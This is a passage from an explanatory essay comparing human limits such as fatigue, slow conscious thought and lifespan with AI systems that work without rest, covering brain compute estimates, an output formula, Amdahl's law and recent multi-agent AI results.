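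Neurons use glutamate to signal to each other, but too much of it outside the cells is toxic. Wiehler and colleagues proposed that hard thinking makes it build up there, so the brain has to cut back on effort while it recycles the excess. The scans cannot confirm this directly because they measure all the glutamate in a region, and nearly all of it is inside cells. More glutamate also does not always go with less effort. *Neurometabolic predictors of mental effort in the frontal cortex*, a 2025 study of differences between people, found that willingness to make a high mental effort was greatest at intermediate levels of glutamate.

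The effect on performance is better established than the chemistry. *Interstitial Ion Regulation in Cognitive Fatigability and Delayed Recovery*, a 2026 review, notes that activity in the front of the brain can rise during a long task before performance clearly drops, as if the brain were compensating. After a working-memory task, brain activity took several minutes to return to its earlier pattern, and longer if the task was harder.

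The economist John Pencavel used records from British munitions factories in the First World War to measure fatigue over whole weeks in *The Productivity of Working Hours* (2014). Up to about 49 hours a week, output rose in proportion to hours. Beyond that, each extra hour added less, and people who worked 70 hours produced little more than people who worked 56. This was manual work with countable output. Nobody has an equally clear curve for scientists or lawyers, whose limit might be higher or lower.

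### Neurons, nerves and working memory

Neurons send signals as brief electrical pulses, or spikes. Some can briefly fire hundreds of times a second, but neurons in the cortex average a few spikes a second or fewer. Spikes travel at about 1 metre per second along thin, uninsulated fibres and at up to about 100 metres per second along thick, insulated ones. At 10 metres per second, a spike takes 15 milliseconds to cross 15 centimetres of brain. A signal in a computer covers the same distance in about a billionth of a second.

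*Artificial Stupidity*, a paper on human limits and AI design, reports that the brain takes up to 100 milliseconds to process a complex image. If each neuron needs 5 to 10 milliseconds to respond, there is time for only 10 to 20 steps in a row. The brain does so much in so few steps because billions of neurons work in parallel.

Deliberate thought benefits much less from working in parallel. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller concluded that people can hold seven items in mind, give or take two, and later researchers have put the figure nearer four. An item can contain several pieces of information, so someone who knows the date of the moon landing can hold 1969 as one item instead of four digits. People also struggle to make two decisions at once, and when two tasks compete, the response to the second is delayed. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time.

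### The estimate of 10 bits per second

A bit is the amount of information needed to settle a choice between two equally likely options. Choosing among n equally likely options takes log₂ n bits, so picking one of eight takes 3 bits. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) used this unit to compare the speed of very different human activities. They counted only differences that matter to the task. In typing, for example, that includes which key someone presses but not how hard they press it.

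A fast typist writes 120 words a minute, or 2 a second. At 5 characters per word, that makes 10 characters a second. If all 26 letters and the space were equally likely, each character would carry log₂ 27, or about 4.8 bits. But English is so predictable that a character carries only about 1 bit on average, which gives:

2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

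Typists really do depend on this predictability, because they slow down sharply when they have to type random letters.

Finger speed does not seem to be the main limit. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a scrambled Rubik's Cube and then solve it without looking. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so memorising one means taking in about 65 bits. One record holder memorised the cube in about 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits per second. A competitor in a card-memory contest memorised a shuffled pack in 12.74 seconds. A pack has about 2²²⁶ possible orders, so the rate was roughly 18 bits per second.

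Zheng and Meister's survey includes these rates:

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 4.9 |
| Choosing a response in a reaction test | about 5 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Playing StarCraft professionally | 10 |
| Studying a Rubik's Cube | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | about 13 |
| Memorising a pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |
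| Speaking, across 17 languages | 39 |

The figure for reaction tests comes from a line of research that began in 1952. *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* describes how William Hick varied the number of options in such a test and found that reaction time grew in step with the logarithm of that number:

T = a + b × log₂ n

T is the reaction time, n is the number of options, a is the time that does not depend on the number of options, and b is the extra time per bit. The rate is 1 ÷ b. At 5 bits per second, b is 0.2 seconds, so each doubling of the options adds 0.2 seconds. Pointing with a computer mouse is about as fast. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* measured it at 4.8 to 6.4 bits per second.

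The senses take in far more. The 6 million cone cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second. Zheng and Meister estimate that the information rate of sensory input is about 100 million times that of behaviour, and nobody has fully explained the difference. Even a single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits per second, as much as the whole person does in these tasks.

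Critics mostly object to what the estimate leaves out. According to the New York Times (2024), the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei thinks it omits the unconscious signals that control movement. Paradromics, which makes brain implants and so has an interest in the matter, calculated that describing a person's posture alone takes about 465 bits per second. It assumed 14 groups of joints with 10 positions each, measured 10 times a second (14 × log₂ 10 × 10 ≈ 465). This calculation repeats the mistake of giving every typed character 4.8 bits. A knee that was straight a tenth of a second ago is probably still nearly straight, so most of the measurements add little new information. The true figure for bodily control could still be well above 10 bits per second.

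Meister accepts that unconscious processing might be faster, but says in Neith's Caltech magazine article, *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*, that he knows of no case where anyone has shown it. Jiang (2026) argues in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that the estimate captures the slowest and most compressed part of a larger system. For example, someone solving a Rubik's Cube chooses a few turns a second, while nerves, muscles and the sense of touch handle the details of each turn. The measurements also don't show whether people form plans faster than they can express them.

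The estimate is best read as roughly 10 to 50 bits per second for tasks that people do consciously. It is a poor measure of intelligence because it counts the choices people make, regardless of how much thought went into them. When a chess player chooses one of 30 legal moves, the choice conveys at most about 5 bits of information. If the player thinks for five minutes first, the rate is less than 0.02 bits per second, whether the move is brilliant or a blunder.

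### Size and energy

The brain uses about 20 watts, which physiologists can calculate from the oxygen that blood loses as it passes through the brain. That is roughly a fifth of the energy the body uses at rest, though the brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight.

Making a brain faster would take more space and energy. In insulated nerve fibres, speed rises roughly in proportion to diameter, but volume rises with the square of diameter, so doubling the speed takes about four times the volume. In uninsulated fibres, speed rises only with the square root of diameter, so doubling the speed takes 16 times the volume. *Efficient coding predicts synaptic conductance* concludes that evolution usually made neurons in the brain send as many bits as possible per unit of energy, rather than per second. In its model, strengthening a synapse beyond its natural level lowers this efficiency.

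Signals take longer to cross a bigger brain because they have further to go. Jiang describes how mammals have partly avoided this delay. Their brains grew several thousandfold in volume over evolution, yet the main brain rhythms kept similar frequencies, perhaps because a small number of thick, fast fibres connect distant regions. Thick fibres take up space, so a brain that used them everywhere would have to be even larger.

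A baby's head has to fit through the mother's pelvis, which limits its size at birth. Some anthropologists think the energy a mother can supply during pregnancy is the stricter limit. But a newborn's brain is less than a third of its adult size. Most growth happens after birth, so birth limits adult brain size less than people often suppose. Still, adults cannot enlarge their brains the way engineers can add processors to a computer.

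### How much computing a brain does

In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Joseph Carlsmith compared four ways to estimate the compute needed to do what a brain does. He measured compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication.

One method estimates the brain's computing power by counting the signals that cross its synapses. A brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and Carlsmith assumed that the average neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second. That gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals per second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each signal, it would need 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second to match the brain.

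Another method is to take a part of the brain whose job engineers can reproduce, find how much compute that job needs, and scale up to the whole brain. *Artificial Stupidity* cites an estimate of this kind, based on robot vision programs that detect edges in images, of 100 million million (10¹⁴) instructions per second.

Physics limits how much computation the brain can do. Landauer's principle sets the minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, which is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. A brain running on 20 watts can therefore erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. If each FLOP needs at least one erasure, the brain can do at most about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP per second. Carlsmith also considered comparing how much information brains and computers move between their parts, but did not get a reliable figure this way.

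He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to match the brain, and put the chance that it takes more than 10²¹ at under 10%. A single leading AI chip can already do about 10¹⁵. Much of the uncertainty is about how much the details inside a neuron matter. Farisco, Evers and Changeux stress in *Is artificial consciousness achievable?* (2024) that real neurons are much more complicated than artificial ones, with separate branches that handle different types of input. If the brain's abilities depend heavily on that complexity, 100 FLOP per signal may be too few.

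These figures make it hard to argue that brains have far more raw processing power than any computer could have, but they all depend on having the right software.

### Lifespan

It takes 25 years or more to train a research scientist, who may then work for about 40. Some abilities start to decline well before the end of that career. In *When Does Cognitive Functioning Peak?* (2015), Joshua Hartshorne and Laura Germine found that speed at a symbol-matching task peaked around the end of the teenage years, while vocabulary kept growing into people's sixties. Ageing may therefore make an expert slower even as their knowledge grows.

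Death is a harder limit because nobody can copy what an expert has learned straight into a successor, as developers can copy a trained model. Experts have to teach through language. At 13 bits per second, a student who listens to teachers for 6 hours a day, 200 days a year, for 20 years receives about 1.1 billion bits, or 140 megabytes. Zheng and Meister estimate that recording the strength of every synapse in a brain would take up to 5 × 10¹⁴ bits, several hundred thousand times as much. The comparison exaggerates the loss, because many patterns of synapses could store the same knowledge. Even so, every generation has to rebuild its skills through years of practice.

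### Limits that may help

Some of these limits may have benefits. If sleep helps form memories, as some explanations hold, people do part of their learning while asleep, and counting those hours as idle is a mistake. A language model doesn't sleep, but if its weights are fixed, it doesn't retain what it learns from its work. If machines also need a separate period to absorb their experience, they lose part of the advantage of running continuously. But brains may need sleep for this only because of how neurons work, and one copy of a machine could work while another trains.

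The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence similarly argues that human communication is slow. According to Genewein and colleagues, he defines a system's "embodiment factor" as its internal processing capacity divided by the rate at which it can receive and send information. Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and Zheng and Meister's figure of 10 bits per second would give a human a factor of about 10¹⁴ FLOP per bit. A computer with the same processing power and a 10-gigabit network connection would have a factor of only 100,000 FLOP per bit.

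Lawrence argues that people can communicate so little information that they have to think in abstractions and build detailed models of the world and of each other. Machines can exchange raw data in bulk, so they may never need to do this. Jiang's account of language fits what Lawrence says about people. A few words can convey a lot because the speaker and listener already share a language, a history and a situation, and the words only have to update what they share.

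A narrow channel cannot by itself be enough to produce abstract thought. Zheng and Meister calculated from published recordings that a tethered fly steered in one dimension at just 0.62 bits per second, and flies are not known to think abstractly. Other constraints can also force a system to find general patterns. For example, a language model has to fit what it learns from trillions of words into a limited number of weights, which makes memorising everything inefficient. Genewein and colleagues think that training on human text gives models human abstractions at least to some degree, but they consider it unclear whether this is enough. Lawrence's argument is a good reason to expect machines to think differently from people, but it gives weaker support to the claim that they will think worse.

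### Tools, writing and institutions

People have worked around their limits for thousands of years. Few people can multiply two six-digit numbers in their heads, but anyone who knows the method can do it on paper, which holds the intermediate results that working memory cannot. Books preserve knowledge after their authors die. Hospital staff all need sleep, but they can keep a hospital open all night by working in shifts.

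Brain implants are a more speculative way around the limits. Elon Musk has said his company Neuralink aims to overcome the slowness of communicating through fingers. Zheng and Meister predict that his brain would still communicate at about 10 bits per second through an implant, so he could just as well use a telephone. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that perhaps no amount of neural engineering can get past the speed limit on conscious thought. Jiang is more hopeful about modest gains, especially for people whose injuries or illnesses block the normal routes of communication. But he expects the gains to shrink as implants improve, because the user still has to decide what to say.

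Institutions extend human limits further than any implant has, but their members must still communicate through speech and writing. Ten people form 45 pairs who might need to talk, and 100 people form 4,950. Large organisations cope by dividing the work and passing summaries up and down the hierarchy, which saves time but loses detail at every step.

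## Calculating what working without rest is worth

A simple formula separates what a machine gains by never resting from what it gains in other ways:

Output = Q × H × N × C

- **Q** is quality-adjusted work per hour, meaning the useful work that one worker does in an hour, less whatever others have to correct or throw away.
- **H** is the number of hours each worker puts in per week.
- **N** is the number of workers. For AI, these are instances, the running copies of a model.
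- **C** is the share of effort that the group does not lose to coordination, for example through misunderstandings or duplicated work. It is 1 for someone working alone.

Let one unit be the work a typical skilled employee does on a task in an hour. An employee who works alone for a 40-hour week produces 1 × 40 × 1 × 1 = 40 units. A week has 168 hours, so a machine that works equally well and never stops produces 168 units, or 4.2 times as much.

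Sleep accounts for the smaller part of the difference between a 40-hour working week and the full 168 hours. Someone who sleeps eight hours a night is awake for 112 hours a week, so giving up sleep would multiply their waking hours by only 168 ÷ 112 = 1.5. The other factor, 112 ÷ 40 = 2.8, comes from hours that people spend awake but not at work. They need some of those hours to eat and recover, but law and custom also help set the length of the working week. An employer can cover all 168 hours in shifts with the equivalent of 4.2 full-time employees.

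Speed and copying can make a much bigger difference:

| Worker | Q | H | N | C | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 1 | 40 | 1 | 1 | 40 |
| One equally skilled machine that never stops | 1 | 168 | 1 | 1 | 168 |
| One machine ten times as fast that keeps office hours | 10 | 40 | 1 | 1 | 400 |
| A thousand equally skilled machines that lose half their effort to coordination | 1 | 168 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 84,000 |
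| One machine that works a fifth as well and never stops | 0.2 | 168 | 1 | 1 | 33.6 |
| A million machines that cannot do the task | 0 | 168 | 1,000,000 | 0.5 | 0 |

A week has 168 hours, so working without rest can produce at most 4.2 times the output of a 40-hour week. The thousand machines in the table would still produce 500 times as much as one person if they ran only 40 hours a week. If Q is zero, the output is zero no matter how many machines there are or how long they run.

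The formula is an approximation. Q differs from task to task, so each task needs its own calculation. Adding up units makes sense only for work that people can divide and count, such as translating documents.

### Whether machines need rest too

H is 168 only if a machine can work all week. In 2020 Yijing Watkins and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory reported on an artificial network that seemed to need something like sleep. It was a spiking neural network, whose units send brief pulses as neurons do. It became unstable after a long period of continuously learning patterns from unlabeled images. The researchers then fed it various kinds of random noise. Noise that rose and fell in slow waves, like the brain's activity in deep sleep, worked best and made the network stable again.

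Garrett Kenyon, one of the researchers, explained that the problem arises only in networks that closely imitate biology. Most AI researchers never encounter it, because their software can regulate the activity of a whole network at once. Language models are networks of this more artificial kind. Their weights also normally stay fixed while people use them, so continuous learning cannot make them unstable during that time.

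Computers break down, but too rarely to make much difference to H. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 chips, or roughly one every three hours, mostly from hardware faults. That works out to one interruption per chip every five or six years, so an instance running on eight chips would stop about once every eight months. At 99% uptime, H would still be 166 hours.

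Long tasks cause a decline that looks more like human fatigue. An agent's context window fills up as it works, and *Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2023) found that language models made worse use of information in the middle of a long context than at either end. Cursor, a company that makes AI programming tools, thinks a single agent drifts off course on long projects because it has to keep both the details and the wider goal in its context. Cursor therefore gives planning and coding to separate agents.

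Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher, proposes a simple model of this decline in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026). He assumes that an agent has a constant chance of failing for every minute a person would need to do the task. On this model, an agent that completes half of one-hour tasks will complete 25% of two-hour tasks, about 6% of four-hour tasks and 0.4% of eight-hour tasks. The failure rate can fall, since better models make fewer errors and can catch more of them before they do harm.

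Machines can also recover faster than people. Software can start a fresh instance within seconds and give it a summary of the work so far, although the summary may leave out something important. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) describes a similar idea for software copies of human minds, which might still get tired. Their owner could save a copy while it was rested and go back to it whenever the working copy began to tire.

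Retraining need not interrupt the work either, because developers can do it on other chips. The factor of 4.2 is therefore about right for a machine that can do the job.

### Advantages other than endurance

Three lists of machine advantages cover much the same ground, and most of the items on them have nothing to do with rest. Bostrom drew up his for *Superintelligence* (2014). Sotala was writing about hypothetical digital minds, whereas Genewein and colleagues had current AI systems as examples. The table sorts their main items by the part of the formula that each would increase:

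| Part of the formula | Bostrom | Sotala | Genewein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work per hour (Q) | Faster parts and signals, more parts, more storage, software that engineers can edit | Faster and more parallel processing, better algorithms, new mental modules, freedom from human biases | Faster input and output, faster internal processing, larger working memory |
| Hours (H) | Reliability and long life | Freedom from boredom and fatigue | Ability to move to another computer |
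| Instances (N) | Duplication | Copying | Exact copying, including memories |
| Coordination (C) | Shared goals and memories | Perfect cooperation, better communication, transfer of skills | Rapid sharing of experience |

Sotala points out that even a mind working 10% faster than its rivals gains more than an extra month every year. But the speed of a machine's parts is a poor guide to how fast it thinks. Bostrom noted that microprocessors run about ten million times faster than neurons can fire. However, a language model needs billions of calculations to produce a single token.

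Copying is the clearest advantage today's systems already have, since a new copy of a trained model can start work as soon as there is hardware to run it. As Sotala acknowledges, many of the other items depend on how easily engineers can understand and change a digital mind. Developers can change any weight in a neural network, but they often cannot predict the effect.

Copies might also cooperate much more easily than people do. In large human groups, individuals are tempted to leave the work to others because their own contribution makes little difference. Sotala suggests that copies built without any self-interest would not have this problem. Genewein and colleagues add that an AI chief executive could communicate with every employee directly, which would reduce the need for layers of managers.

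However, identical copies do not automatically work well together. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* reports that Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent AI at OpenAI, found cooperation very difficult to train. Earlier models had learned to reason alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their work.

### How copies can pool what they learn

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argued in 2023 that digital copies have another advantage because they can pool what they learn. Suppose 1,000 copies of a network each study a different document. The training program calculates the weight changes for each copy, averages them and applies the average to every copy. The copies stay identical, and each has learned something from all 1,000 documents. Hinton compared this to 10,000 people who all know something as soon as one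 of them learns it.

This method can transfer far more data than language can. One set of changes to a trillion weights, at 16 bits each, comes to 16 trillion bits. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection could carry that in under half an hour, while a person listening to speech at 13 bits per second would need almost 40,000 years to take in as much. Most of those bits carry little new information for the network, so the comparison overstates the machine's advantage, though the advantage is still very large.

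Developers already train large models in roughly this way, on thousands of chips at once. After training, the advantage mostly disappears. If a model with fixed weights solves a problem for one user, its other copies don't have access to that solution unless the first copy saves it where they can read it or the developers use the record for further training.

Shared records also have limits as teaching material. Genewein and colleagues note that watching someone else's decisions may not be enough to learn to make good ones. For example, a video of a driver who brakes suddenly may not show the child that the driver saw by the road. Pooling also lets many copies gather experience at the same time, but it doesn't reduce the total experience a network needs.

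### Whether more work adds up to greater intelligence

Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence:

- **Speed superintelligence** can do everything a human mind can, but much faster. At a million times human speed, it could do about a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.
- **Collective superintelligence** is a large group of lesser minds that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation.
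- **Quality superintelligence** is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

Working without rest might contribute to speed or collective superintelligence, but it does not directly improve quality. In his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the science-fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, running at very high speed, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of dog life. It presumably would not. A dog's Q for algebra is zero, so it would produce no algebra however long it thought.

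Human minds are different because people can record their ideas and build on them. Brains have changed little over the past few thousand years, but in that time people have gone from counting on their fingers to general relativity. A thousand years of fast human-level thought could therefore achieve a great deal. Genewein and colleagues argue similarly about AI. They accept that running more copies makes no single copy more intelligent, but they find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level instances, each running orders of magnitude faster than a person, would together be a superintelligence.

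To meet the paper's standard for superintelligence, a system would have to do ten years of work by 20,000 experts, or 200,000 expert-years, in about one year. By the formula, a million expert-level instances, each working ten times as fast as a person for 4.2 times as many hours, would put in 42 million expert-years annually. They would meet the standard even if they lost 99% of their effort to coordination.

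This result depends on every instance having expert ability at every part of the job. If they all lack a skill the problem requires, they are in the same position as Vinge's dog. Sotala also discusses James Bach's objection that companies and governments are already intelligent agents more powerful than any individual, so AI would only give them more of what they already have. Sotala replies that an organisation can add people but can't make them think faster, and that it becomes less efficient as it grows.

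Extra attempts help as long as a system has some chance of success. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 1%, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and 500 give more than 99%. With p = 0, the chance remains zero. In a review of ways to measure AI agents, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, cites AlphaCode, a DeepMind program for programming contests. AlphaCode solved almost no problems on its first attempt, over 15% with 1,000 attempts and over 30% with a million. More attempts let it solve problems it had seemed unable to solve, but the thousandfold increase from 1,000 to a million only about doubled its score.

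### What limits the gain from more machines

Some steps have to wait for others, however many workers there are. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl worked out what this means for computing. If a fraction f of a job can be split among n processors and the rest cannot, the job gets faster by this factor:

Speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ n)

Suppose a battery project would take one researcher 100 days, with 80 days of planning, programming and analysis and 20 days in which test batteries charge and discharge. If the researcher's part divides perfectly, f is 0.8. Ten AI instances would do that part in 8 days, so the project would take 28 days and be 3.6 times faster. A thousand instances would finish the project in just over 20 days, about 5 times faster, and even a billion could not exceed 5 times. One tireless instance would do the researcher's part 4.2 times faster, but the project would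 take 39 days and be only 2.6 times faster.

Amdahl's law assumes that the job stays the same size. Sotala notes that the computer scientist John Gustafson replied that people with more processors usually take on bigger problems. A laboratory with enough equipment could test a hundred battery designs in the same 20 days. It would learn far more, though it would not get its first result any sooner.

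Genewein and colleagues expect such delays to slow AI research as well. Even a digital researcher who works at superhuman speed has to wait for large experiments to finish, and making better chips requires physical work that nobody can speed up indefinitely. This also limits the "speed explosion", in which AI researchers design faster computers, then run on them to design the next generation sooner. If building each generation takes a year, the cycle can't be shorter than a year, even if the design work takes only a minute. More intelligent researchers might avoid some of the delay by choosing better experiments and so needing fewer of them, which extra copies of the same researcher can't do as easily.

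Copies also tend to make the same mistakes. The formula for repeated attempts holds only if the attempts are independent and something can recognise a correct answer. Suppose a model gets a question right in 40% of its attempts and gives the same wrong answer in the other 60%. If a program can check the answers, five attempts give a 92% chance of finding the right one. If the copies vote instead, the wrong answer usually wins, and adding voters makes that more likely. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), which METR cites, Bradley Brown and colleagues found that on tasks without an automatic check, majority voting and similar methods stopped helping much after several hundred attempts.

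Letting the copies talk to each other does not always solve the problem. *Može li biti previše AI agenata?*, an article in the Croatian technology magazine Bug, describes an experiment by researchers at NTT Research and Harvard. Each agent saw only part of a national flag, and the group had to agree on the country by exchanging guesses. Groups of 16 did best. Smaller groups couldn't gather enough evidence, while larger ones split into opposing camps whose members confirmed each other's guesses. The best size is probably different for other tasks, but the experiment shows how adding agents can make a decision worse.

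Human teams reduce this risk partly by combining people with different training and experience. Developers can give copies of a model different instructions, but Genewein and colleagues say it is an open question how far that can replace real diversity.

### What longer and larger efforts have achieved

METR's RE-Bench (2024) was an early test of how people and AI agents benefit from extra time. It consisted of seven open-ended tasks in AI research, such as making a program run faster. With a total of two hours per task, the best agents scored about four times as high as human experts. With eight hours, the humans were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored about twice as high as the best agent. The 32 hours were spread over several attempts, and only the best one counted, so the result does not show what happens when one person keeps going for 32 hours.

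The models in that test are long out of date, but METR found a similar pattern in July 2026. METR (2026) introduced the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a human and an agent would achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better buy on smaller budgets and the human on larger ones. The task was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR started six agent runs from a record of 85.56 seconds, which people had already worked hard to reach. From interviews with two leading contributors, it estimated that each further 1% improvement took about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500.

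After spending more than $10,000, METR estimated horizons of $0 to $3,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR retested their final programs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements. In most runs, experiments accounted for 70–90% of the cost, so cheaper or faster thinking would have saved relatively little.

Running an agent twice doesn't necessarily double the gain, even if the agent can beat a person on a budget of $1,000. METR compares this to picking apples. An agent that knows only certain kinds of improvement soon finds the easy ones, so a second run has few left to find. People are slower but can reach apples higher up the tree.

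The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* compares the horizons with an estimated $250,000 of total human effort on the contest. It also notes that METR had not tested the newest models at the time, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. Even stronger models have come out since, so the horizons are probably out of date.

In September 2026, OpenAI made a far larger effort, on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had not known whether, under these equations, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly could reach unlimited speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) proves that it can when a smooth outside force acts on it, which resolves one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Science News' *AI may have solved one of math's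 biggest puzzles, raising controversy* reports that the 166-page proof passed a check in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

The successful group had around 10,000 agents working at once and found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. If all of them worked the whole time, they put in 880,000 hours, or about 460 years of full-time work by one person. People working eight hours a day would have put in roughly 30 hours each over the same period. Working without rest therefore multiplied the hours worked by about 3, compared with about 10,000 for the number of agents.

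The Navier–Stokes work also took about 130 billion output tokens and 2.7 million messages between agents. Each of the 10,000 agents averaged about 40 tokens a second over the 88 hours, perhaps 15 times as fast as a good typist. That speed was useful, but far short of the millionfold advantage that comparisons between neurons and chips suggest.

People still guided the search. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as autonomous but under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. According to OpenAI, its researchers chose the problems and gave different groups of agents different versions of the question. Nearly 100 agents then solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. This result persuaded the researchers to move agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and show them the solution. The researchers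 also used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to pass useful ideas between groups, and switched to a further-trained version of the model partway through.

According to Understanding AI, Brown had no evidence that the run needed 10,000 agents and thought 1,000 might have done nearly as well. OpenAI had not tried the smaller number because such runs are expensive, and its researchers estimated that this one cost millions of dollars. Brown gave the multi-agent method less than 10% of the credit and most of the rest to the underlying model's ability. In the formula's terms, the model's Q for this kind of mathematics was already above zero, and the extra agents brought the result sooner.

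Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5 fit this explanation. The biggest improvement came from going from one agent to ten, according to Understanding AI. With a two-hour limit, 100 agents did much better than 10 or 30, but the smaller teams caught up when they had more time. Researchers from Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley, got a different result in September 2026. On some benchmarks, their teams scored higher than single agents that had plenty of time, and there was one task the single agent could not do at all. Teams may therefore sometimes add abilities as well as speed, though these were only a few examples.

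Economists describe the gain from adding workers with a number λ (lambda), the "stepping on toes" parameter. In its simplest form, n workers make progress n^λ times as fast as one. If λ is 1, nobody gets in anyone else's way. Ord estimated λ at 0.5 to 0.7 for teams of GPT-5.6 Sol agents, which is similar to estimates for human teams. At those values, a hundred agents would work 10 to 25 times as fast as one, and 10,000 agents would work 100 to 630 times as fast. C, the share of effort not lost to coordination, would be 10% to 25% for the hundred agents and 1% to 6% for the 10,000.

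Returns like these matter most for AI research, where faster progress could lead to more capable models. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist Ramez Naam argues that predictions of an intelligence explosion assume much better returns than experiments have found. One illustrative model assumes that twice as many AI researchers would write twice as many papers. Another assumes that doubling the research workforce would make software improve about 2.6 times as fast. Naam thinks the clearest evidence from large teams points to logarithmic gains or worse in solving harder problems. If the gains are logarithmic, going from 1,000 agents to 10,000 helps no more than going from 10 to 100.

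Naam also notes that OpenAI's token use per researcher rose 124-fold, while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. This is weak evidence about the value of extra AI work, because the supply of chips also limits the number of experiments, and a few good experiments may be worth more than many poor ones. Brown does not expect AI teams to make AI research 100 times faster any time soon, but he has not ruled out a threefold speedup.

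## Comparing how much experience people and machines need

A machine that never rests can work at most 4.2 times as many hours as someone with a 40-hour week. That would help little if the machine needed a thousand times as much experience to learn a job. If it could gain experience only in real time, it would take about 240 years to learn a skill that takes a person a year of full-time work. A thousand copies that pooled their experience could learn it in about three months, but they would need a thousand places to practise.

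The objection from **sample efficiency** applies to premise 3 of the everyday argument, that machines can match humans at each kind of task that takes thought. A learner is more sample-efficient the less experience it needs to reach a given level of skill. For some kinds of work, nobody can supply large amounts of experience, so a machine that needs much more of it than people do might never match them.

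### Counting words, hours and nerve signals

In a June 2026 essay, *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimated that someone who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in roughly 200 million tokens by adulthood. He put the training data of leading models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. A model trained on 20 trillion tokens has therefore processed 100,000 times as many as that person, and one trained on 200 trillion has processed a million times as many.

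Similar gaps appear in other skills. The machine figures in the last two rows below come from *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, an essay on the forum LessWrong that argues most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons.

| Skill | A person | A machine |
|---|---|---|
| Language | About 200 million tokens by adulthood | Tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens |
| Driving | About 20 hours of practice | About 200 million miles for Waymo's driverless cars and 10 billion for Tesla's supervised ones |
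| The video game StarCraft II | Well under a year of play to become competitive | About 18 years of recorded human games, then 13,300 years of self-play, for DeepMind's AlphaStar |

The table somewhat exaggerates the gap. Waymo's total includes miles its cars drove with passengers after they had learned to drive, and AlphaStar reached Grandmaster rank, well above a competitive level. Still, no reasonable correction would reduce 13,300 years to one year.

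Yann LeCun has used a different count to argue that children actually receive more data than language models do. In 2024 he estimated how much visual information reaches a child's brain by the age of four:

2 million nerve fibres × 10 bytes per second × 16,000 waking hours × 3,600 seconds per hour ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes

That is 1,150 terabytes. He compared it with a training set of 10 trillion tokens, which takes up 20 terabytes at 2 bytes per token, so the child had received over 50 times as much.

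LeCun's figure for how much data each nerve fibre carries is probably too high. Measurements on guinea pigs suggest about 10 *bits* per second, an eighth of what he assumed. The two eyes also see much the same scene, so the second adds perhaps 20% to the information from the first. With both corrections, the child has received about 86 terabytes by age four. Some openly released models have since been trained on about the same amount, 40 trillion tokens or 80 terabytes.

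Patel's estimate is far lower. He put everything a person senses before adulthood at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, much less than the text a leading model trains on. The estimates differ so much mainly because they use different units. A child who looks at a wall for an hour receives a great many nerve signals, but a short description would capture nearly everything in them.

Blind and deaf people provide better evidence than either count. Patel points out that they miss most of the visual or auditory data but have the same general intelligence as everyone else. Deaf people who rely on sign language and reading also take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language. So the volume of sensory data can't be what makes people learn quickly, though some contact with the physical world may still be necessary.

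### Evolution and earlier experience

People don't start from nothing, and one reply to the objection is that evolution served as their pretraining. The human genome limits how much information evolution could have passed on. It has about 3 billion letters of four kinds, and each letter carries 2 bits, for a total of about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Zheng and Meister estimate that recording the strength of every synapse in an adult brain would take up to 5 × 10¹⁴ bits, about 80,000 times as much.

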